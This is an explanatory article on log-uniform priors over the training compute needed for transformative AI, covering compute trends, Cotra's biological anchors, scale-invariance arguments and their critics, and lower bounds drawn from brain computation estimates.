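# Log-uniform priors over the training compute needed for transformative AI

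## Forecasting AI from the compute needed to train it

A log-uniform prior over training compute is a probability distribution over the amount of computation needed to train an AI system that could transform the world economy. Some forecasters use it to estimate when that transformation will happen. The forecaster chooses the lowest and highest plausible amounts and gives every factor of ten between them the same probability. If the limits are 10^24 and 10^41 arithmetic operations, each of the seventeen factors of ten gets about 6%. The distribution is called a prior because it represents what the forecaster believes before looking at more specific evidence.

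Forecasts of this kind treat computation, or "compute", as the main input to AI progress. One reason is that AI systems given more training, in which they adjust numerical parameters in response to data, have fairly regularly turned out more capable. Compute is also easier to track than ideas, because it depends on chips and money. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends, investment and the regular relation between training and performance among the forecasting inputs that carry real predictive information, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

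### What the forecasts are about

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To make this measurable, forecasters often use a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, for example from 3% a year to 30%.

Other forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Its central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

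Forecasts depend heavily on which target the forecaster picks. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 expert survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey. Compute-based models and prediction markets now centre on the 2030s.

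### The size of training runs

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would need about twelve days. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one AI system, excluding the compute later used to run it. Because these totals vary so widely, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and often write 1e24 for 10^24.

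GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By 2023, the largest training run in the data behind Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases of AI models, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

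The Grok 4 figure is an uncertain estimate of the frontier (the training compute of the largest run so far) in late 2026. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question for forecasters about whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. If the frontier had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Either the largest runs stopped growing for a while, or someone has trained a bigger model without publishing its training compute.

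The public record doesn't show which, because most labs keep their training compute secret. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This works only if different developers get similar results from similar compute, and there is now evidence that they do not. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some much less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

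Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's strongest models may well be exceptions that took more compute, and tentatively suggests 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them. Nesov also guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These are an informed outsider's guesses. The best estimate for the largest run of late 2026 is still about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though an undisclosed run somewhat above 10^27 is hard to rule out. As a round number, 10^27 is close enough to use, since it is probably off by a factor of two or so, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude on a scale of seventeen.

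### Better methods count as more compute

Raw FLOP totals leave out much of the progress in AI, because better methods get more out of the same computation. Forecasters therefore also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated year. Nesov, for instance, estimates that methods that became available during 2026 give about a threefold gain. If that is right, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that uses them can achieve what took 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the earlier methods, so it counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute relative to those methods.

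McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. This makes forecasting from compute harder but does not invalidate it. Forecasts would have to depend more on algorithmic progress, which outsiders mostly cannot see, and less on training compute, which they can estimate from chips and budgets.

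A single efficiency multiplier is also a simplification. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson points out that many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of a network at a time, might save a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. So a gain measured at one scale may not hold at another, and anyone forecasting many orders of magnitude beyond present runs has to make an assumption about how gains change with scale.

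### From a requirement to a date

A compute-based forecast has two parts. The forecaster needs a probability distribution over the compute requirement, which is the smallest training compute that would produce transformative AI with the methods of a stated year. The forecaster also needs a projection of how much effective compute the largest training run will have in each later year. Write R for the requirement and C(Y) for the effective compute available in year Y, both by the standard of the same year's methods. Then

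P(enough compute by year Y) = P(R ≤ C(Y)).

In a made-up example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a 20% probability to transformative AI requiring 10^28 FLOP of training compute, 30% to 10^30, 30% to 10^34, and 20% to no amount being enough. The largest training run so far has used 10^27 FLOP, and effective compute grows tenfold every two years.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Probability | Available at the end of | Cumulative probability |
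|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 20% | 2028 | 20% |
| 10^30 | 30% | 2032 | 50% |
| 10^34 | 30% | 2040 | 80% |
| No amount is enough | 20% | never | |

The median date is 2032. If effective compute grew half as fast, the dates in the table would become 2030, 2038 and 2054, and the median would move to 2038 even though the distribution over the compute requirement stayed the same. At the original growth rate, moving ten percentage points of probability from 10^30 to 10^34 would move the median to 2040.

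To project effective training compute, forecasters commonly multiply three trends: spending on a single run, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She expected the largest run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling roughly every two years. She also expected FLOP per dollar to double every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years. From 2025 on, these rates add up to about 0.4 OOMs of effective compute a year. Spending and hardware account for 0.27 OOMs of that, well below the 0.7 OOMs a year that Epoch AI finds for raw training compute since 2020.

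Cotra expected a slowdown partly because spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. The model caps spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, and it also assumes that progress in hardware and algorithms levels off. A nearer limit is the length of training runs. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

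Even a perfect projection would only give the date when enough compute becomes available. Developers might still lack suitable data, or regulators might stop them. But somebody might also find a route that needs less compute and that the distribution left out, such as a system with very uneven abilities that still transforms the economy. Cotra guessed that such delays and shortcuts roughly cancel.

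### Cotra's six hypotheses

Cotra's distribution over the requirement comes from six hypotheses, each anchored in biology. Under the three neural network hypotheses, a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, and would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. These hypotheses differ in horizon length, the time the model has to act before it gets one useful piece of feedback, which ranges from a second to about 32 years. Training compute is the computation per second times the horizon in seconds times the number of pieces of feedback, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more compute. These three hypotheses have median estimates from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. The genome hypothesis uses the same method but takes the number of parameters from the amount of information in the human genome. The lifetime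 hypothesis starts from the computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP, and the evolution hypothesis starts from the computation in all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra then weighted each hypothesis by the probability that it describes the cheapest way to transformative AI:

| Hypothesis | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% |
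| Neural network, short horizon | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

The weighted mixture is a probability distribution over the training compute that transformative AI would require with 2020 methods. Cotra combined it with the projection of available compute and got a median of 2052 for the year someone could afford the training run. She rounded this to 2050 as her median for transformative AI itself.

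Cotra's distribution puts more probability in the middle of the range than a log-uniform distribution would, because the neural network hypotheses hold 65% of the weight. Each hypothesis also relies on its own estimates of brain computation, parameter counts, data needs and horizons, so a reader who doubts one of these estimates has to rework part of the model.

### The log-uniform prior as a simpler alternative

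A log-uniform prior can take its two end points from biology, usually the lifetime and evolution figures. It ignores the hypotheses in between and spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude from one end point to the other, because someone who does not know the scale of a quantity has no reason to favour one factor of ten over another.

The idea is older than Cotra's report. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed it in 2014 for research problems of unknown difficulty in general, not AI specifically. Davidson used it in 2021 as one of several ways to connect compute with the probability of AGI by 2036. In forum exchanges that year, people who found Cotra's mixture too elaborate, or too dependent on its weights, used the log-uniform prior instead. Carl Shulman used it in 2023 as a first approximation to argue that transformative AI is unusually likely to arrive while training runs are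 growing unusually fast.

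## Why each factor of ten gets the same probability

Write a and b for the lower and upper bounds, and C for any amount of training compute between them. The log-uniform prior has the density

p(C) = 1 / (C ln(b/a)), for C between a and b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A density is probability per unit, in this case per FLOP. At 10^31 FLOP it is a tenth of what it is at 10^30. But there are ten times as many FLOP between 10^31 and 10^32 as between 10^30 and 10^31, so both ranges end up with the same probability. Adding up the density from a to C gives the probability that the requirement R is no higher than C:

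P(R ≤ C) = log(C/a) / log(b/a).

The base of the logarithm cancels, so any base gives the same result. In base ten, the formula is the number of orders of magnitude between a and C divided by the number between a and b. With bounds of 10^24 and 10^41, each order of magnitude gets 1/17, or 5.9%, and each doubling gets 1.8%. The probability that 10^30 FLOP would be enough is 6/17, or 35%. The median is 10^32.5 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^32. The mean, about 2.6 × 10^39, is nearly seven orders of magnitude higher and not much use here, because the largest values dominate an average of FLOP rather than its logarithm.

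Spreading the probability evenly over FLOP would strongly favor the highest order of magnitude, even though it seems just as neutral. Between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, 90% of the range lies above 10^40, so 90% of the probability would too. The chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough would be about one in a hundred billion. A forecaster who started with no idea of the order of magnitude would end up 90% sure that it was the highest one. The result would also depend heavily on the upper bound. Raising the bound to 10^42 would put 90% of the probability above 10^41, whereas under the log-uniform prior it would only lower the share of each order of magnitude from 5.9% to 5.6%.

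### The argument from a change of units

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, recommended the 1/C form in the 1930s for unknown quantities that can only be positive. He argued that the form stays the same when the quantity is raised to a power, as Robert, Chopin and Rousseau explain in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008). For example, some methods of measuring the charge of an electron give e and others give e². A prior proportional to 1/e for the charge becomes a prior proportional to 1/e² for its square, so physicists who start from different measurements don't contradict each other. Other transformations that keep a quantity positive do not preserve the form.

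The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, derived the same prior from a change of units. He imagined two observers whose watches run at different rates and who both want to estimate how often some event happens. The argument carries over to compute. Suppose one forecaster counts the requirement in FLOP and another in a different unit, so that the second forecaster's figure for any amount is k times the first's. (If the other unit is the petaFLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP, k is 10^-15.) Call their densities f and g. To give the same amounts of compute the same probabilities, they need

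f(C) = k g(kC).

Jaynes's rule of consistency is that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. If neither forecaster knows anything about the scale of the requirement, they have the same information, so f and g must be the same function:

f(C) = k f(kC), for every k.

Setting C = 1 gives f(k) = f(1)/k, so the density has to be a constant divided by the amount. This density is scale-invariant, meaning its formula stays the same when the quantity is multiplied by any constant. The bounded version keeps this property wherever the two ranges of numbers overlap. The range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP is 10^9 to 10^26 petaFLOP, and the density is 1/(39.1 C) in both units because ln(b/a) depends only on the ratio of the bounds.

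Jaynes's equation requires the prior density to have the same shape and height whether we measure compute in FLOP or petaFLOP. A flat prior doesn't meet this condition, because its height changes with the units even though it stays flat. The condition amounts to giving equal probability to any two ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and 10^35 to 10^36 FLOP. This is an assumption about what it means not to know the scale, and anyone who rejects it can also reject the algebra's conclusion.

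John Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) rejects Jaynes's argument about two observers who use different units, at least as a matter of logic. If one observer measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that one figure will be 60 times the other, so they are not in quite the same state of knowledge. Norton accepts this kind of reasoning only when swapping the two descriptions leaves the problem unchanged. His example is a glass that holds water and wine in an unknown ratio x between 1:2 and 2:1. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" and replacing x with 1/x gives exactly the same problem. The density 1/x respects that symmetry, but so do infinitely many others. A similar swap for compute, exchanging high and low requirements around 10^32.5, would only require the prior to be symmetric about that point on a logarithmic scale, so a bell curve centred there would satisfy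 it as well as a uniform distribution would.

Norton is right that the argument from units falls short of a proof. It does put the burden on anyone who favours one order of magnitude over another to give a reason. And the case for compute does not rest only on units, which are a slightly artificial example when everybody counts in FLOP. Better algorithms also multiply the requirement by a constant, if they save the same factor at every scale. A forecaster with a log-uniform prior for the methods of 2020 then has a log-uniform prior for the methods of 2026, with both bounds lower by the same factor. (If Davidson is right that many innovations save more at large scales, this holds only roughly.)

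### Why the prior needs bounds

A constant divided by C is not a probability distribution over all positive numbers. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude, and each must get the same probability, so the total is either zero or infinite when it should be 1. The integral of 1/C from a to b is ln(b/a), which grows without limit as b rises or a falls towards zero. Statisticians call such a prior improper.

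Jeffreys used it anyway, letting infinity stand for certainty, with the awkward result that every finite range has a prior probability of zero. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) describes Jeffreys's prior as the most widely accepted answer for a scale parameter (roughly, a quantity that sets the size of other quantities), but says many people still distrust it because it conflicts with the standard axioms of probability.

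Statisticians can often use an improper prior because the data turn it into a proper distribution. For the rate of some event, a prior proportional to 1/rate works well if they have seen the event at least once. If they have seen no events, the posterior still does not add up to one, a case that Jeffreys overlooked, according to Robert and colleagues. Forecasters of transformative AI are in much the same position. They have seen only failures, and ruling out every requirement below 10^27 FLOP still leaves infinitely many orders of magnitude above it.

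So a forecaster has to choose bounds, and scale invariance doesn't help in choosing them. Jaynes did not see this as a defeat, because he regarded complete ignorance as an idealisation, like a point in geometry, and thought that in practice people always know something about scale. No real problem would look the same at the size of an atom and at the size of the galaxy. Over the range that a person cannot narrow down any further, he thought, the argument still applies and the prior still has the 1/C form. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* similarly treats the improper prior as the limit of a proper one that covers several orders of magnitude around the values of interest. Cutting the prior off at both ends answers the objection from the axioms, but the forecast then depends on the bounds chosen.

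### Cotton-Barratt's argument

Cotton-Barratt reached the same shape by a more practical argument that does not require complete ignorance. He asked how to prioritise work on problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate, even to within an order of magnitude. His examples include building an economically efficient fusion reactor and machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate fairly well what it would take.

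Cotton-Barratt starts by assuming that each problem has a difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending at least D solves the problem completely. This is a simplification, since resources differ in quality and people may be lucky or unlucky, but he doubts that accounting for this would change the expectations much. The model is meant for one-off problems that do not belong to any obvious class of similar tasks. Splitting such a problem into parts and timing the first few does not help much in estimating D, because a single part may hold nearly all the difficulty.

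The assumption suits training compute well, because the compute requirement is a threshold by definition. However, Cotton-Barratt counts everything people spend on a problem, whereas the compute requirement applies to a single training run, so a thousand runs of 10^27 FLOP would not meet a requirement of 10^30 FLOP.

Next he makes "no good idea of the order of magnitude" more exact. It means roughly that there is no amount X for which the person gives more than a 30% probability to D lying between X and 10X. The 30% is adjustable, and a lower figure means deeper uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, such a person's beliefs about D should form a fairly smooth curve, because the many small uncertainties blur together. The curve will probably have a single peak, unless the person has distinct ideas about how someone might solve the problem. It cannot be very narrow, or some tenfold range would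 hold more than 30% of the probability.

A smooth, wide curve is never far from flat over a short stretch, so Cotton-Barratt replaces it with a flat box. He admits that the box is never exactly right. In the example he draws, it is seldom off by much more than a factor of two over the central range, and he thinks that even so crude a model could improve on the estimates people were using. (He also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper bound, for people who know essentially nothing about the problem.)

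A log-uniform prior can be a good approximation to a bell curve. For example, a log-uniform prior from 10^24 to 10^41 assigns 5.9% to each order of magnitude. A bell curve centred on 10^32.5, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, assigns about 8% per order of magnitude at its peak and 1.9% at the bounds. The two stay within a factor of two of each other from about 10^25.5 to 10^39.5. Between 10^27 and 10^30, the bell curve assigns a total of 17.3% and the log-uniform prior 17.6%.

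The box implies what Cotton-Barratt calls logarithmic returns. If x and y are the ends of the box, the chance of success after using z units of resources is log(z/x)/log(y/x), the same formula as for the compute requirement. Each doubling of the total adds the same chance of success, while the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/z. On the 17-order range, going from 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP adds 1.8 percentage points. Adding the same 10^27 FLOP to a run of 10^29 adds only 0.025 points.

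The argument supports a flat prior over a few orders of magnitude, but the 30% test is not enough to justify one over seventeen. A bell curve with a standard deviation of only 1.3 orders of magnitude passes that test, and it falls to half its peak height about 1.5 orders of magnitude to either side. A forecaster with those beliefs could use a flat prior about three orders of magnitude wide, but would be badly wrong to extend it from 10^24 to 10^41. The wider prior is justified only if the forecaster is unsure between all seventeen orders of magnitude.

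### Flat in what?

Jaynes's derivation and Cotton-Barratt's box both draw on the long-standing principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to cases that nobody has a reason to tell apart. Its best-known difficulty is that the probabilities depend on how someone describes the cases.

Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, illustrates the difficulty with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every edge length is equally likely, the probability that a cube has an edge of no more than 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³. If every face area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4, because a cube with a 1 cm edge has a 1 cm² face. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that any other power of the edge length would give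 yet another answer. Puzzles of this kind go back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked in 1889 how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether the chord's distance from the centre, its end point or its midpoint is uniformly distributed.

A forecaster might spread probability evenly over a model's loss instead of over the logarithm of its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data. Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls as C^-0.05, where C is training compute, so that ten times as much compute cuts loss by 11%. In arbitrary units, loss then falls from 0.0631 at 10^24 FLOP to 0.0316 at 10^30 and 0.0089 at 10^41. A forecaster who doesn't know how low the loss of a transformative model has to be might treat all values between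 0.0631 and 0.0089 as equally likely. The first six orders of magnitude of compute account for 0.0315 of the total fall of 0.0542, so they would get 58% of the probability, compared with 35% under the log-uniform prior.

Another forecaster might prefer a measure of ability that rises with compute, such as a score that grows as C^0.15. The table compares these choices, along with FLOP and its reciprocal (the number of systems that one FLOP would train), over the range from 10^24 to 10^41.

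| Prior flat in | Most probability in any tenfold range | 10^24 to 10^30 | 10^27 to 10^30 | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP (C) | 90% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 10^40.7 |
| A score growing as C^0.15 | 29% | 2% | 1.4% | 10^39.0 |
| Orders of magnitude (log C) | 5.9% | 35% | 18% | 10^32.5 |
| Loss falling as C^-0.05 | 13% | 58% | 24% | 10^28.9 |
| Reciprocal of FLOP (1/C) | 90% | almost 100% | 0.1% | 10^24.3 |

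Cotton-Barratt's 30% test excludes priors that are flat in FLOP or in its reciprocal, since both put 90% in a single order of magnitude. It does not exclude priors that are flat in the loss or in the score, and these disagree about the range that matters most for the next few years, 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP. The prior that is flat in the loss gives this range a probability of 24%, and the one that is flat in the score gives it 1.4%. Being unsure of the order of magnitude is therefore not enough to determine the forecast, because the forecaster also has to choose which quantity to be indifferent about.

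Defenders of the log-uniform prior have a partial answer, which van Fraassen lays out before rejecting it as a general solution. Using the log-uniform prior for every positive quantity removes many of the contradictions. If a cube's edge lies between 1 and 3 cm, the log-uniform probability that it is at most 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 63%. The probability that a face's area is at most 4 cm², given a range of 1 to 9 cm², is also 63%, because raising a quantity to a power multiplies both logarithms by the same number. Likewise, if loss falls as C^-0.05, where C is compute, a log-uniform prior over loss implies one over compute. The same holds for FLOP and its reciprocal.

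This works for multiplication and powers but fails when addition is involved. Van Fraassen's example is a glass with 10 cc of wine and water, at least 1 cc of each. The chance that at least half of it is water is 27% with a log-uniform prior over the share of water, but 50% with one over the ratio of wine to water. The results differ because the share divides the water by the sum of both liquids, so it is not a multiple or power of the ratio. According to Norton, Jaynes conceded in a 1973 paper that his method could not solve the wine and water problem. The problem leaves so much open, and so allows so many symmetries, that no probability distribution can respect them all.

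The wine and water problem also arises for compute. Suppose loss equals 0.05 + C^-0.05 in the same arbitrary units, where 0.05 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. A log-uniform prior over this loss assigns 50% probability to the first six orders of magnitude of compute, rather than 35%. Scale invariance doesn't determine whether the prior should be log-uniform over the total loss or only over the part above the floor.

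There are still decent reasons to choose compute. A compute-based forecast estimates when the largest training run will pass a certain number of FLOP, so it needs a distribution over that number. Starting from loss requires an extra assumption about how loss depends on compute far beyond present runs. The compute requirement is also easy to think of as a product of uncertain factors, as in Cotra's neural network estimates. If each factor is uncertain by a multiple, so is the product, which supports using a logarithmic scale. This reasoning does not show that the distribution on that scale is flat, since multiplying many independent factors tends to give a bell curve.

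A log-uniform prior can put too much probability near the top of a very wide range. In one of the 2021 forum exchanges, a commenter who defended the prior as a general rule of thumb made an exception for doubly exponential ranges, where the exponents themselves differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose that 2^(2^10) FLOP is too little for some task and 2^(2^100) is enough. A log-uniform prior puts the median at about 2^(2^99), because about half the exponents between 2^10 and 2^100 are above 2^99. The commenter preferred a guess of about 2^(2^50). A prior flat in FLOP has the same problem between 10^24 and 10^41, where it puts nearly all the probability near the upper end.

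The range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP is much too narrow to need a second logarithm, since the exponent does not even double. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the exponent moves the median only from 10^32.5 to 10^31.4 and raises the share of the first six orders of magnitude from 35% to 42%. It also loses scale invariance, so the probabilities depend on the unit of compute. If the forecaster counts in petaFLOP, the exponents run from 9 to 26 and the same six orders of magnitude get 48%.

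### Ignorance of scale and the biological figures

A forecaster who takes the bounds from biology knows something about scale. By Jaynes's test, a person has prior knowledge of the scale if changing it makes the problem look different. A requirement of 10^25 FLOP is about ten times the computation in a human lifetime, while a requirement 10^10 times larger is about a millionth of the computation in all of animal evolution. Those look like very different claims about how hard it is to build a mind, so the forecaster is not ignorant in Jaynes's sense. Some of the knowledge also concerns the middle of the range, since anyone who finds Cotra's neural network hypotheses at all informative has a reason to treat some orders of magnitude differently from others.

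Norton goes further and denies that any probability distribution can express complete ignorance. Someone who knew nothing would believe every claim that might be true or false to the same degree, even when one claim is broader and contains another. A requirement between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would be as credible as one between 10^24 and 10^35. The log-uniform prior makes the wider range eleven times as probable, which is a definite opinion, and Norton thinks such priors express partial ignorance at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-running dispute along these lines. Critics say that the principle of indifference extracts information from ignorance, and its defenders reply that any unequal assignment would claim even more knowledge. Some critics would instead use a range of probabilities, possibly everything from 0 to 1, or no probabilities at all, which may be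 more honest but does not produce a median date.

Defenders of the log-uniform prior mostly do not claim complete ignorance. Cotton-Barratt calls his model "a starting point if you don't know where to begin" and warns against using it blindly, because people often know more than the model contains. For example, we may not know how hard fusion is, but we know that spending another $100 will not solve it today. The 2021 commenter called the log-uniform estimate a fine first guess from a single consideration and expected people to go further.

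This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the case for the prior. Once a forecaster has evidence about the middle of the range, ignorance no longer justifies giving each order of magnitude the same probability. How much this matters depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a forecaster finds Cotra's hypotheses mildly persuasive and makes each order of magnitude from 10^30 to 10^36 twice as probable as each of the others. The median barely moves, from 10^32.5 to about 10^32.8. But the probability of a requirement between 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP falls by about a quarter, from 18% to 13%, and training runs will reach that part of the distribution first.

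## Choosing the lower bound: insects, brains and one human lifetime

Forecasters usually justify the lower bound by comparing it with the computation done by nervous systems, since nothing else has produced general intelligence. The comparisons range from one minute of a fruit fly's brain activity (about 10^11 FLOP) to thirty years of a human's (about 10^24 FLOP).

### A fruit fly for a minute

Shulman made the least demanding comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). He thought that nobody could build AGI with the computation a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute. A fly has roughly 10^5 neurons, a millionth of the human number. If the human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the fly's performs about 10^9, or a little under 10^11 FLOP in a minute. AI researchers had that much computation decades ago. Building AGI with it would have meant matching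 a human mind with a tiny fraction of the computation an insect's brain performs over its life, and Shulman doubted that engineers could be so much more efficient than biology.

He allowed one exception, the calculator. A person who spends 100 seconds multiplying two seven-digit numbers uses about 10^17 FLOP of brain computation, while a computer needs only one FLOP. Arithmetic suits machines that are fast, reliable and work one step at a time, whereas nobody could rewire an ant's brain to do it. So the insect argument assumes that general intelligence isn't like arithmetic. That assumption seems safe, but it rests on a judgement about the task rather than on evidence about insect brains.

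The argument only excludes very small amounts of compute. Shulman said that in the 2000s he would have held a roughly uniform prior over values such as 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations, which are far above the amount for any insect.

### How much computation a brain performs

The higher candidates depend on an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He consulted more than thirty experts but is not a neuroscientist, and he describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

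Carlsmith's main method, summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between them. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the brain's synapses carry a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. Multiplying the signals per second by the FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

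Working out whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which over 10^11 neurons gives the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits within that range too, though he is less sure, and he expects slower or rarer kinds of signalling to add little. The usual estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

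Carlsmith also tried scaling up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate, but the results varied much more. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations per second, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire imply 10^16 to 10^20. It is hard to put much weight on either estimate because both start from the same thin layer of tissue, and Carlsmith also gives them little weight.

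Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough, whereas a lower bound requires an amount that would be too little. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. Basing a lower bound on 10^15 FLOP/s therefore assumes that engineers will not do much better than the brain. Carlsmith found the arguments that his range is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low.

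### Two weeks or thirty years

Davidson's lower bound is what he calls brain debugging compute. He supposes that the first AGI will use at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to remove bugs and check that it works. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^6 s = 10^21 FLOP.

Under this hypothesis, there is no chance of AGI until someone uses that much compute to develop a single system, and Davidson starts his log-uniform prior there.

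A probability of exactly zero is hard to defend when the brain estimate is so uncertain, and Davidson says he does not literally believe the hypothesis. But two weeks is a very small allowance, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

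Lifetime compute, the computation in a human brain from birth to about age 30, is a closer analogue of a training run. A child starts with few skills, learns from experience, and ends up generally intelligent. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

The choice of age hardly matters, since stopping at 15 would lower the result by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. The brain estimate matters much more:

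| Brain computation (FLOP/s) | Brain debugging compute (FLOP) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10^19 | 10^22 |
| 10^15 (central estimate) | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| 10^17 (high end of the range) | 10^23 | 10^26 |
| 10^21 (under 10% chance of needing more) | 10^27 | 10^30 |

Even without the last row, lifetime compute is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, nearly a quarter of the distance from 10^24 to 10^41.

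Neither Davidson nor Cotra treats lifetime compute as a minimum. Davidson's lifetime hypothesis gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest training run reaches 10^24 FLOP, so half of its probability lies below that. A prior that starts at lifetime compute rules out any artificial system becoming generally intelligent with less computation than a person needs to grow up. Present methods may well need at least that much, but biological evidence cannot show that every artificial system will.

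### Why one lifetime may be far too little

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Cotra suggests that babies may have a head start in recognising faces, in the structure of language, and in how objects move and where their edges are. A neural network normally starts from random numbers and has to learn all of this from its training data, unless its designers find a way to build it in. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, calls evolution's contribution "special sauce", and thinks the biggest source of uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is how much special sauce it needs.

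Neural networks have also needed much more experience than people. Cotra calculates that GPT-3 read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on about 200 lifetimes of play, and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar on about 10,000. Training GPT-3 still used less than lifetime compute, because its network was far smaller than the brain. A network that performed 10^15 FLOP for every second of GPT-3's reading would have needed 10^26 FLOP.

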